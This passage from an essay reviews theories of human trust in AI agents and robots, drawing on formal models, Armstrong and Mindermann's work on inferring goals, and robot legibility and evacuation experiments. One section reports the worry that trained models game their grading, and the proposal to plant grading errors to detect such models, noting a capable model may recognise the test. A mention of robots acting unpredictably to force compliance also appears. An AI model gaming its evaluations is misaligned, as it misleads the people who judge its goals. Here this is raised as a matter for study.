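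The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these authors. Let c be the agent's competence, meaning the probability that it achieves whatever it is trying to achieve. Let g be the probability that its goal matches the person's. If it achieves the right goal the person gains G, and if it achieves a wrong one the person loses L. If it achieves nothing, the person neither gains nor loses. The expected value of handing it the task is then

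c[gG − (1 − g)L]

With G = 10 and L = 40, the part in brackets is 50g − 40, which is positive only when g is above 0.8.

| | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| g = 0.7 | −2.5 | −4.5 |

A more competent agent is worth more in the top row but does more harm in the bottom row, because it is better at achieving a goal that is too likely to be wrong. In general, greater competence helps only when g is above L/(G + L), so a person needs to be surer of the agent's goals when the possible harm is worse.

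This also answers Williamson. An agent with c = 0.5 and g = 0.9 and an agent with c = 0.9 and g = 0.5 both have a product of 0.45, but the first has an expected value of 2.5 and the second has one of −13.5. A person who knew only the product could not make even today's decision sensibly.

The result depends on the assumption that an incompetent agent is harmless. If a failed attempt costs 20, greater competence reduces the expected harm whenever g is above 0.4. With g = 0.7, the expected value improves from −12.5 to −6.5 as c rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the person would still do better not to use the agent. The search robot is similar, because a gunman it misses can kill a soldier whatever the robot's priorities. Doubts about goals matter most when an agent can do far more damage by succeeding than by failing.

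The illustration also implies that people who seriously doubt an agent's goals should trust it less when they learn that it has become more capable. Experimenters could test this prediction against the performance view, in which better performance raises trust unless the person considers the results themselves bad.

### How different goals can produce the same behaviour

The main objection to the two-belief view is that people may be unable to estimate competence and goals separately. They usually see only what an agent does, and a clumsy agent with one goal can act just like a skilled agent with another. For example, the cautious robot with the bad camera and the hurried robot with good sensors both advised the soldier to go in unprotected.

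In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; presented at NeurIPS 2018) showed how general this problem is. They studied machines that try to learn what humans want by watching them, but the mathematics applies equally to a person watching a machine.

They describe an agent by a reward function R, which states what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The agent's policy π is the complete list of what it does in every situation. An observer knows π and looks for a planner and a reward function that satisfy

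p(R) = π

This is one equation with two unknowns. For any reward function, some planner makes it true. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always produces π, just as a person with a fixed habit acts the same way whatever they want.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and can call or fold. She has a full house, and the only hand that beats it is a pair of tens, which would give Bob four of a kind. If Bob's cards are random, the chance that he holds the tens is 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and there are at least two explanations.

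| | If Alice wants money | If Alice wants to charm Bob by letting him win |
|---|---|---|
| How she judges Bob's hand | By the odds | By his confident manner |
| What she concludes | She will probably win | She will probably lose |
| What she does | Calls | Calls |

In this hand, the two goals are opposites, because whatever Alice wins, Bob loses. If she wants money, she has judged the hand well, but if she wants to charm Bob, she has misjudged it and will almost certainly take his money by accident. We can infer her skill or her goal from her call only if we already know the other.

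The same trick works for any agent. If an explanation fits the agent's behaviour, so does one that reverses the goal and has the planner pick whatever is worst for the new goal, because the two reversals cancel out. For instance, a search robot might want the worst for the soldier but have wiring that swaps "safe" and "dangerous". In a dangerous building, it thinks there is nobody to hurt the soldier, so it recommends protective gear to waste the soldier's time. In a safe building, it thinks there are gunmen, so it recommends going in unprotected. Its advice is right in both cases, but the robot would become deadly if an engineer repaired its wiring.

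A natural response is that this robot is absurdly contrived and we should prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's most surprising claim is that simplicity does not help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra symbols. The reversed explanation is therefore about as simple as the original, and simplicity cannot choose between them.
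2. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the whole policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. Some nearly useless explanations come close to this minimum. One is that the agent wants nothing and simply follows its policy. Another is that it wants to do exactly what it does and always succeeds.
3. A sensible explanation has to record which acts were mistakes and how large they were. This takes extra information, so it is probably longer than the useless ones.

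They prove the first two steps for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. They conjecture the third, citing evidence that people's judgements of what is rational are complicated and vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person.

More observation does not remove the problem, because the observer in their model already knows every action the agent takes. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, explains this in terms of probability. Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. If we start by thinking that Alice is nine times as likely to want money as to want Bob, and both explanations predict every move she makes, the odds will still be nine to one after a thousand hands.

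This ambiguity matters less for trust than it may seem, because a soldier who knew what a robot would do in every situation could decide when to follow it without knowing its goals. But real observers have seen only some of an agent's behaviour and have to guess the rest, and agents can change. If Alice gets better at reading Bob, she will keep calling if she wants money but fold if she wants to charm him. The ambiguity is therefore most dangerous when someone repairs, upgrades or redeploys an agent based on its past behaviour.

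Modern AI systems raise a version of the problem that does not depend on clumsiness. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised the worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading (*Forbes Australia*, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026).

A model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is high marks may both do very well when graded, in which case their marks are good evidence of competence but poor evidence of goals. In the illustration above, suppose a user estimates g at 0.7, and excellent marks raise the user's estimate of c from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing g. The expected value of delegating a task to the model falls from −2.5 to −4.5, so better marks should make the user less willing to delegate.

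### How observers can tell competence from goals

People constantly judge what others want and how good they are at getting it, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals are likely. For example, most of us assume that a poker player can read her own cards. A soldier can assume that the army did not buy a robot designed to harm its own side, and that the robot's sensors do better than chance. These two assumptions are enough to rule out the robot with the swapped wiring.

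Atkinson and Clark warn that autonomous agents do not share human senses, reasoning or experience, so the shortcuts people use to judge each other are likely to mislead them about these agents. For example, people can safely assume that a person who gives fluent medical advice understands some medicine, but the same assumption is riskier with a machine.

Watching an agent perform varied tasks can remove much of the remaining uncertainty about its goals. Earlier work cited by Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can largely recover the goals of a perfectly rational agent by watching it in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's own result applies when the observer knows nothing about the agent's rationality. Most real cases lie between these two, and an observer can then infer the agent's goals from a well-chosen task with only a modest assumption about its rationality.

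For example, a soldier could tell both of the search robots that the chance of a threat in the next building is 30%, and ask what to do. The cautious robot, whose threshold is 5%, will recommend the gear, while the hurried one, whose threshold is about 47%, will not. The question distinguishes the robots because their answers no longer depend on their sensors. The soldier still has to assume that each robot understands the figure and acts on it, but this is far easier to accept than a full theory of the robot's mistakes. Xie and colleagues used their simulated drones to study whether people can make such distinctions from ordinary behaviour.

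To detect a model that games its grading, an examiner needs tasks where the most helpful answer is not the one that scores best. The examiner could plant an error in the grading and see whether the model exploits it. Exploiting the error is strong evidence about the model's goals, but leaving it alone is weaker evidence because a capable model may have recognised the test.

An agent or its designer can also communicate its goals directly. Malle and colleagues think this is easier for goals than for capabilities, since a robot can display the path it intends to take but has no equally simple way to show what it can do. The designer of the search robot could publish its two weights. In the poker example, reading Alice's program would settle the question, provided that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance.

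Direct communication works less well for agents whose goals nobody wrote down. Atkinson's project tried to measure the internal states of autonomous systems that correspond to benevolence, but this was too difficult with the methods of 2015. An agent's statement about its goals is also behaviour, and an agent that wanted to mislead people would make the same statement as an honest one. Mayer and colleagues mention early persuasion experiments in which people judged a speaker's trustworthiness by whether the speaker had a motive to lie. A statement of goals is therefore most useful when people have an independent reason to believe it, such as an inspection by someone who does not profit from the agent's use.

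These replies only partly answer the objection. People can often judge competence separately from goals, but to do so they need assumptions, suitable tasks or honest information, and a record of good results does not provide any of these by itself.

### Whether people can trust machines at all

Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine. As Carli and Najjar describe the argument in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, to trust someone is to count on their goodwill. The trusted person must be free to betray us, know what we expect, and deserve blame if they let us down. A robot has no goodwill and nobody can sensibly blame it, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a bridge. On this view, people who seem to trust a robot are actually trusting the experts who built it.

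"Reliance" here means an expectation based on past performance, not the act of following advice. In this usage, the performance view would not be a theory of trust.

The objection is partly about words. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue in *Trust* that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as other people. An earlier paper, *Principles of trust for MAS*, treats reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of trust and builds up to the kind that involves morality and reputation. Someone who prefers to keep the word for relationships between people can still ask why a soldier expects a robot to help, and whether beliefs about the robot's goals affect that expectation. Carli and Najjar themselves accept that people trust machines, but they think it is more useful to ask how much trust is suitable, and for what purpose.

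The two-belief view also requires less of an agent than the philosophers do. A robot that gives the soldier's health 80% of the weight in its decisions has a goal that suits the soldier, even if it feels nothing and deserves no blame when it fails. But the objection does show that benevolence and integrity do not apply to machines unchanged. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, so Atkinson and Clark wanted to find out whether people can see an agent as benevolent without believing that it had a choice. If they cannot, they may judge a robot's goals as they would a thermostat's settings, and betrayal will affect their trust in it much less than it would affect trust between colleagues.

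## The view that trust is certainty about what the agent will do

In the certainty view, people trust an agent when they can confidently predict how it will respond to what they do. Schoeller and colleagues set out this view in 2021, drawing on active inference, a theory of the brain associated with their co-author, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The view is newer than the performance and two-belief views and has less data behind it. But it addresses how sure people are of their estimates, which the other two views mostly leave out.

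### Trust as control through another agent

In active inference, perception and action both depend on prediction. People predict what they are about to sense using a generative model, a set of beliefs about which hidden causes are likely and what each would make them see, hear or feel. A soldier's generative model of the search robot might include beliefs about how often buildings contain gunmen, how often the camera misses them and how the robot weighs safety against speed.

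The surprise of an event is −log p, where p is the probability the person gave it beforehand. If a soldier is 90% sure that the robot will call the next building safe, the surprise is 0.11 (using natural logarithms) if it says "safe" and 2.30 if it says "dangerous". The average, weighted by the two probabilities, is 0.33. Active-inference researchers call this expected surprise "uncertainty". It is 0.69 for a soldier who has no idea what the robot will report and so gives each answer a 50% chance.

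People can reduce surprise by changing their beliefs or by making the world more predictable. They also explore unfamiliar things to improve their mental models of them. Schoeller and colleagues suggest that this exploration is why curious operators have so many accidents with industrial robots.

Precision, the inverse of a belief's variance, applies to plans as well as to facts. A person has a precise plan when they are confident that a sequence of actions will lead where they expect, and this confidence makes them commit to it more firmly. People usually have such confidence about their own bodies. When someone moves their arm, the sensation matches what they predicted, so they feel that they caused the movement. If another person lifts the arm, they feel it move without having predicted it, and so don't feel in control.

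A familiar tool can become part of what a person controls in this way. Schoeller and colleagues give the example of a driver who stops thinking "I am driving my car" and starts thinking "I am driving to Liverpool". They describe trust as the same sense of control extended to another agent, or more exactly, as the precision of action plans that involve that agent.

This explains why trust should help people plan ahead. If a soldier is 95% sure of each of the robot's responses, and the responses are independent, the soldier can plan 13 steps before the chance that everything goes as expected falls below half. At 70%, the soldier can plan only one. According to Schoeller and colleagues, people who can plan only one step ahead with a partner find the partnership stressful and go back to habits they are sure of. For the soldier, that could mean wearing the gear in every building.

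### Goals at the top, skill at the bottom

The certainty view also accounts for benevolence and competence. Active inference treats action as a hierarchy, in which broad goals guide narrower ones, which guide movements. In an example from Schoeller and colleagues, a researcher presses keys to write a paragraph, which is part of getting a paper accepted. They place benevolence at the top of the hierarchy, with the goals that motivate the agent, and competence at the bottom, in how well its movements suit the task. Trust can therefore fail because a person is unsure what the agent's goals are or how well it can achieve them.

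The search robot does not fit this scheme neatly. Its reward weights belong at the top, but its weakness is a bad camera, which is a fault of perception rather than movement. For the scheme to cover the robot, "motor skill" has to mean all the means an agent has of reaching its goals.

Schoeller and colleagues also connect benevolence with similarity. They suggest that people infer shared goals from shared behaviour, which might explain why people more readily adopt robots that mimic them. People may well think this way, but the inference is risky because a robot built to imitate its user could have any goal.

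Schoeller and colleagues concede that they do not know which precision corresponds to trust. Their leading candidate is the precision of beliefs about what the other agent will do in response to one's own actions. A second is how clearly the agent's behaviour reveals its state. A soldier might know exactly how the robot behaves when its camera fails but be unable to tell whether the camera has failed. A third is the precision of a person's prior beliefs about which plans to follow.

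To settle the matter, they propose fitting active-inference models to the choices people make with a partner, estimating each kind of precision for each person, and seeing which one correlates with established measures of trust. They also suggest recording the N1, a brain response about a tenth of a second after an event, which is weaker when people caused or predicted the event. Until someone makes these comparisons, the view is hard to refute, because a researcher who finds one kind of precision unrelated to trust can turn to another.

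### Certainty and a favourable estimate

Suppose a newcomer and a veteran both think the search robot is right two-thirds of the time. In the Beta formula that Guo and Yang use for trust, the newcomer's belief could be Beta(2, 1) and the veteran's Beta(40, 20). Both have a mean of 0.67, so the formula gives the two soldiers the same trust. But the veteran's belief is about 15 times as precise. If the robot then makes a mistake, which adds 1 to the second number, the newcomer's estimate falls to 0.50 and the veteran's only to 0.66.

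For a single decision, this difference in certainty does not matter. If a wrong report costs L, the expected loss from following the robot into one building is

(1 − mean) × L

which is a third of L for both soldiers. Even a soldier who hates risk faces the same gamble in both cases, a one-in-three chance of losing L. Some people dislike not knowing the odds, and for them the newcomer's position would feel worse, but that is a separate preference.

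Certainty matters when people can learn from what happens. Suppose following the robot is worthwhile only if it is right at least 60% of the time. The newcomer should stop after one failure, whereas the veteran should continue until the robot has failed seven times in a row. Checking a report is therefore worth some trouble to the newcomer and almost none to the veteran. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, but greater certainty could have produced that pattern as easily as a higher estimate of its reliability.

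It also matters when losses add up over several decisions. Both soldiers expect between six and seven correct reports over the next ten buildings, but the newcomer should put the chance of seven or more wrong reports at 15%, and the veteran should put it at 3%. If their team can survive a few errors but not seven, the veteran has a much safer plan.

But certainty can also make a plan less attractive. If the team needs all ten reports to be right, the newcomer should put the chance of that at 17% and the veteran at only 2%. The newcomer's estimate is higher because their robot might turn out to be excellent, while the veteran knows that theirs is mediocre.

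Both soldiers also put the chance that the *next* report is right at two-thirds, so they are equally unsure about it, but the veteran is more certain of the robot's general reliability. The veteran therefore trusts the robot more if trust is certainty about the agent's general reliability, but the two soldiers trust it equally if trust is certainty about its next response. An experimenter could show people records of 2 correct reports out of 3 and 40 out of 60, and ask how reliable they think the robot is and how much they trust it.

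### Being certain that an agent is hostile

One objection to the certainty view is that people can be certain an agent will harm them. A soldier may be certain that a captured robot will report the team's position to the enemy, but nobody would say that the soldier trusts the robot.

Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, show the problem by simulating an agent that plays an investment game with four scripted partners. In each round, the agent has 10 points and can invest up to 5. It gains half a point for each point invested if the partner cooperates, and loses the investment if the partner defects. Investing is therefore worthwhile in a single round only when the chance of cooperation is above two-thirds.

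The agent keeps a separate measure of confidence for each partner. After each round, the evidence for or against its current confidence is

α log(p / 0.5)

where p is the probability it had given to the partner's response and α sets how strongly it reacts. A friendly cooperator in this game cooperates 95% of the time, and a hostile exploiter defects 90% of the time. Once the agent knows both of them well, cooperation from the friendly partner adds 0.64α to the evidence and defection from the hostile one adds 0.59α. Its confidence grows almost equally fast in both cases, although it ought to invest in only one of them.

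Over 30 simulated runs, confidence correlated at −0.66 with surprise but at only 0.09 with payoff, too small to distinguish from zero. Shah and Pashea largely built this pattern into the update rule. The more informative result is that confidence made the agent's choices more decisive without drawing it towards good partners. The agent chose exploiters in 24.4% of rounds with the confidence mechanism and 22.6% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

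Schoeller and colleagues can reply that, in their simplest statement, trust is confidence that something will behave "in beneficial ways" that the person can predict, which rules out the hostile robot. The requirement of benefit is grounded in active inference, where a person's model includes the outcomes they prefer, so a good plan is one that reliably leads to those outcomes. A hostile robot does not offer the soldier such a plan, however predictable it is.

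The reply works, but it means that trust is not only certainty. To judge whether an agent's behaviour will be beneficial, people need some estimate of its goals and competence, and that estimate has to be favourable for them to trust it. Certainty then determines how firmly they hold the estimate and how far ahead they can plan with it. On this reading, the certainty view adds to the two-belief view instead of competing with it.

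Certainty about an agent's goal is useful even when the goal is unwelcome. Suppose a soldier knows that the hurried robot has good sensors and recommends protective gear only when the chance of a threat is above 47%. If the soldier would want the gear at any chance above 5%, they should always follow a recommendation to wear it. When the robot advises going in unprotected, the soldier learns only that the chance is below 47% and has to decide alone. The soldier can therefore rely on one of the robot's two recommendations without expecting the robot to look after them.

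People may also comply with an agent because they cannot predict it, as when a pedestrian gives way to an erratic delivery robot. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes methods in which robots behave unpredictably to make people comply over repeated encounters, and treats the resulting loss of trust as a drawback.

Shah and Pashea's simulation shows that certainty about a partner that has treated the agent well can also be dangerous. In one version, the partner cooperates about 70% of the time for 30 rounds, then only 10% of the time. The agent's earlier confidence still influences its choices after the change. Likewise, the veteran who needs seven failures in a row before abandoning the robot could keep following it for some time after its camera broke. The simulated agent with the confidence mechanism still earned more than one without it, so slow revision did not cancel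 out the benefits of commitment.

### How movement reveals a goal

People can become more certain of a robot's goal by watching it move. Robotics researchers distinguish a movement's legibility, which is how quickly and clearly it reveals the goal, from its predictability, which is how well it matches what someone who already knows the goal expects. Legible movement makes people more certain about the top of the hierarchy described above, and predictable movement makes them more certain about the bottom.

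Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, put both properties into formulas. They assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, so that a path becomes less probable as its cost C rises. The probability that an observer gives to a goal G after seeing part of a movement is then proportional to

P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(now)) / exp(−V_G(start))

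where P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given position. In other words, a goal becomes less likely the more of a detour the movement would be if the robot were heading there. Legibility is the average probability given to the true goal G* over a movement of duration T:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, so that early clarity counts for more.

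Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart at the edge of a counter, and a robot's hand starts 60 cm in front of that edge, centred between them. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, but an observer at first thinks both cups equally likely. The cost of a path is its length in centimetres. The table compares a straight reach with one that first swings out until the hand is level with the right-hand cup. The first three rows give the values when the hand has moved 15 cm forward.

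| | Straight reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the right-hand cup | 45.6 cm | 45.0 cm |
| Distance to the left-hand cup | 46.7 cm | 49.2 cm |
| Probability given to the right-hand cup | 75% | 99% |
| Length of the whole path | 60.8 cm | 63.0 cm |

The wide reach makes the goal clear much sooner, but it is 2.2 cm longer. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as exp(−C), so the wide reach is about a ninth as predictable as the straight one. An observer who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for would wonder why it was taking a detour.

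The conflict has no natural limit in Dragan and Srinivasa's model. In their two-goal example, which uses a cost function based on speed, a wider swing always raises the legibility score, so a robot that maximised the score would move absurdly. Real observers would start to think it was broken instead of asking which cup it was reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the path's cost. Their earlier experiments, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), support this. Wider movements made the goal clearer up to the limit, but beyond it people became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

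The formula depends on the observer assuming that the robot is efficient, which is one of the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann think people need. An observer who believed the robot was clumsy could attribute the wide swing to a faulty joint.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their scores on 432 people, who watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. People identified the goal sooner and more accurately when the movement had the higher legibility score. For the dot and the human, but not for HERB, they also said the straighter movement was closer to what they had expected. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, each described a different path. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to push against the other object.

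Predictability depends on the observer as well as the robot. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, suggest estimating what people expect of a robot from the demonstrations they give and the moments when they step in to correct it. They also distinguish predictability from safety, because a robot can predictably make harmful contact.

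The "goal" in this research is usually simple, such as which cup a robot will pick up. A person can know this without knowing how the robot would weigh someone's safety against its own speed. Legibility can therefore make people certain about an agent's immediate target without revealing the priorities that matter most for trust.

### Does clearer behaviour raise trust?

If trust is certainty, people should trust robots more when their behaviour is easier to read. Experimenters have tested this directly, with mixed results.

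In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. The robot moved legibly, predictably, or along an erratic path that still avoided collisions. The researchers chose the erratic paths that were hardest to read.

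In the most ambiguous order, people identified the cup 33% sooner when the movement was legible than when it was predictable. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible robot. Participants trusted the erratic robot least, and one said it had "tricked" them. But they did not trust the legible robot significantly more than the predictable one, even though they could tell much sooner what it was doing. Eighteen people may be too few to detect a small difference. People may also need only a certain amount of clarity, and more may help them work faster without changing their trust.

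People in this study also judged the legible movement to be at least as predictable as the straight one. Dragan and colleagues think participants were rationalising, because the legible movement made the task easier and so seemed in hindsight to be what they would have expected. When 16 other people compared videos without having to guess the goal, they chose the straight movement as the expected one about 70% of the time. Ratings of predictability after a task may therefore partly reflect how well the task went.

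*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger pair of experiments, which separated kinds of trust as well as kinds of clarity. The 322 participants saw illustrated scenarios in which a robot went to recharge its battery. The robot's legibility, predictability and explainability were each either low or high, giving eight versions of the scenario. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines explainability as a robot's ability to communicate the reasons for its decisions. Participants rated their performance trust (whether the robot is reliable and capable) and their moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical).

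| What the experimenters varied | Effect on performance trust | Effect on moral trust | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictability | Yes | No | Yes |

This fits the idea that people can be certain at different levels. Knowing what a robot will do next gives people some evidence that it works properly, but little evidence about whether its intentions are good. Legible behaviour and explanations show people what the robot is trying to do and why, which helps them judge both. A theory in which any gain in certainty raises overall trust would not predict the difference.

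Angelopoulos and colleagues did not detect an effect of predictability on moral trust, but this is weaker evidence that predictability and legibility differ than a direct comparison of their effects would be. Still, a weak manipulation of predictability is unlikely to explain the result. The study also asked how transparent the robot seemed overall, and predictability changed those ratings more than legibility did. Predictability accounted for about 8% of the variation left after the other factors, compared with 3% for legibility, yet only legibility had a detectable effect on moral trust.

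Their second experiment used videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, and 901 people who took part in English, German or Italian. This time Pepper's behaviour was either high or low in transparency overall, so we can't tell from the results which kind of clarity mattered. High transparency raised performance trust by 0.73 standard deviations, acceptance by 0.44 and moral trust by 0.38, and lowered anxiety by 0.30. The first experiment found no effect on anxiety.

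The larger effect on performance trust suggests that clear behaviour reassures people more about a robot's abilities than about its values. Moral trust varied much more between languages than between the two videos. Italian speakers' moral trust ratings were more than 1.1 standard deviations higher than those of English or German speakers, perhaps because of culture or because the translated questions meant slightly different things. Participants in both experiments only looked at a robot and had nothing to lose, so their ratings measure how trustworthy it seemed, not how they would act if they depended on it.

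A more recent test gives the view less support. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) asked 210 people to watch short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and predict what it would do next. Spot either gave no signal or signalled its next action by body movement, lights, speech or text. Participants rated their confidence in the prediction and their trust in the robot to move safely around people, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

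| Signal | Correct predictions | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Body movement | 44% | 4.2 | No improvement |
| Speech | 82% | Above 5.5 | Above 5 |
| Text | 88% | Above 5.5 | Above 5 |

Speech and text made people far better at predicting the robot and clearly more confident. Trust also rose by about half a point, but the differences were not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the study had a good chance of detecting all but fairly small effects. Certainty about a robot's next move may therefore contribute to trust, but people seem able to become much more certain while trusting the robot only slightly more.

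The results for body movement also show that people can be more confident when they are less accurate. People who saw no signal did about as well as they would have by guessing among the six possible answers. People who saw the body movements were right three times as often but were less confident. If trust depends on how certain people feel, they could trust a robot that gives no information more than one that gives useful but unfamiliar cues.

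None of these experiments shows whether people trusted the clearer robots more because they became more certain of what the robots would do, or because what they became certain of was harmless. The robots were going to recharge, fetch a cup or move along a path, which would worry hardly anyone. Some of Spot's messages said that the robot was about to cross and others that the pedestrian was, but Cohen and colleagues grouped the results by type of signal and not by message. Comparing the two messages would help separate the explanations, since both make the robot easy to predict but only one means that the robot will let the pedestrian go first.

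## The view that people rely on agents without weighing competence or goals

The performance, two-belief and certainty views all assume that people act on an opinion they have formed of an agent. In a fourth view, which we can call default reliance, people often follow an agent simply because it offers to lead. They may be used to following it, see it as an authority, want to save effort or respond to it as they would to a person. A soldier who hears the search robot call a building safe walks in without estimating how good its sensors are or how it weighs safety against speed.

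This view is about reliance more than trust, and some of the evidence above fits it. The military students who followed 89.3% of the search robot's reports rated their trust in it below the midpoint of the scale. The view also has a practical argument behind it, because judging an agent takes time and attention, which people usually use agents to save. A soldier who inspected every building before deciding whether to believe the robot, for example, would no longer need its reports.

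### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system and ignore contradictory information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, such as a soldier who hears voices in a building but goes in unprotected because a robot called it safe. It can also lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out, such as a soldier who overlooks a chemical smell because the robot gave no warning.

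In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. How people say they would treat a machine can therefore be a poor guide to what they do.

Psychologists usually explain automation bias in three ways. People prefer to think as little as they can, they make less effort when they share a task, and they believe automated aids are better at analysis than they are. The first two explanations fit the view that people rely on agents without weighing competence or goals, but the third does not. A pilot who obeys an alert because she believes computers are good at reading engine data has made a judgement about competence, even if that judgement is wrong in this case. Automation bias can therefore come from a mistaken belief as well as from a lack of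 thought.

### Appearance and fluent speech

An agent's looks and manner of speaking can raise people's expectations without revealing much about its abilities. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants tried to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in unclear images, with advice from a robot. It made no difference whether a humanlike robot was physically present or appeared on a screen. People trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots modestly more than the least humanlike one.

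A humanlike manner can also backfire. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain study in which people became more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. Perhaps an expressive robot seems more capable, so its errors disappoint people more. If so, its manner affects people by changing what they believe about its competence.

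Fluent writing may also lead people to rely on an agent without weighing its competence or goals. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, use "epistemia" for the tendency to accept AI output because it sounds plausible, without verifying it. They point out that a web search may turn up conflicting sources, which give people a reason to pause, whereas a language model returns a single decisive answer.

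### Following a robot past the exit

Some evidence that people rely on agents by default comes from staged emergencies. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would follow a guide robot out of a building during a simulated fire. The 42 volunteers were mostly college students, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016). People followed the robot even when it had just proved to be a poor guide, and some went with it towards a dark, blocked room.

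The researchers thought participants saw the robot as an authority figure, CBS News reported. But Alan Wagner, an engineer on the project, told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to believe such robots know more than they really do and never make mistakes, which would mean people follow them because they infer competence. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because someone who obeys an authority may follow it even while doubting that it knows the way.

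People did take the robot's performance into account in some conditions. They were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. Errors during the emergency also deterred some people from following it, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that they found no other way to stop people following. Following a robot that had navigated badly earlier may be less foolish than it sounds, because a participant might think it has a separate and better system for fires. Muir and Moray's operators similarly did not let distrust of one component spread to other, independent components.

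The researchers also considered more ordinary explanations. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. In each case they would have followed it however competent they thought it was, but they might not do the same in a real fire.

Virtual reality lets experimenters make an emergency more vivid without endangering anyone. The preregistered study *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared a virtual evacuation with a matched physical one. In both, people were reading an article when a fire alarm sounded, and a robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit rather than a familiar one nearby. Their choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were similar in both settings. Virtual reality therefore seems a fair substitute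 for a staged evacuation, although both may be poor substitutes for a real fire.

In December 2026, the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reported on a larger virtual study, led by researchers at the University of California, Merced, and published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The most detailed news account is a Korean article by 홍 (2026), *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*. About 300 students entered a virtual copy of the real laboratory, exact down to a red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, participants heard screams and breaking glass.

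The guide robot lost its way twice and admitted its mistakes. When the emergency began, it told participants to follow it, and 59% did, passing a safe exit or hiding place on their way towards the fire or gunshots. When the robot switched off, every participant fled to safety or hid, so they evidently took the scenario seriously and could find safety by themselves. Those who followed the robot may still have done so because they thought the experiment required it, since a robot that has switched off gives no one a reason to follow.

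To tell from the 59% whether the robot's mistakes made a difference, we would need to compare these participants with people whose robot had found its way. Following the robot after two mistakes is also consistent with the performance view. In Guo and Yang's formula, someone who starts with α = 9 and β = 1, and gives successes and failures equal weight, still has trust of 9/12, or 0.75, after two failures. It is harder to explain why such a person would walk past a clearly safe exit, unless they thought the robot knew of some danger there.

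The effect of the robot's shape is better evidence for the default-reliance view. 69% of participants followed a humanoid robot and 49% followed a non-humanoid one, although a human shape does not help a robot know where the exits are. The overall rate of 59% is halfway between these, so the groups were probably about equal in size, with roughly 150 people in each. With groups that large, a gap of 20 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

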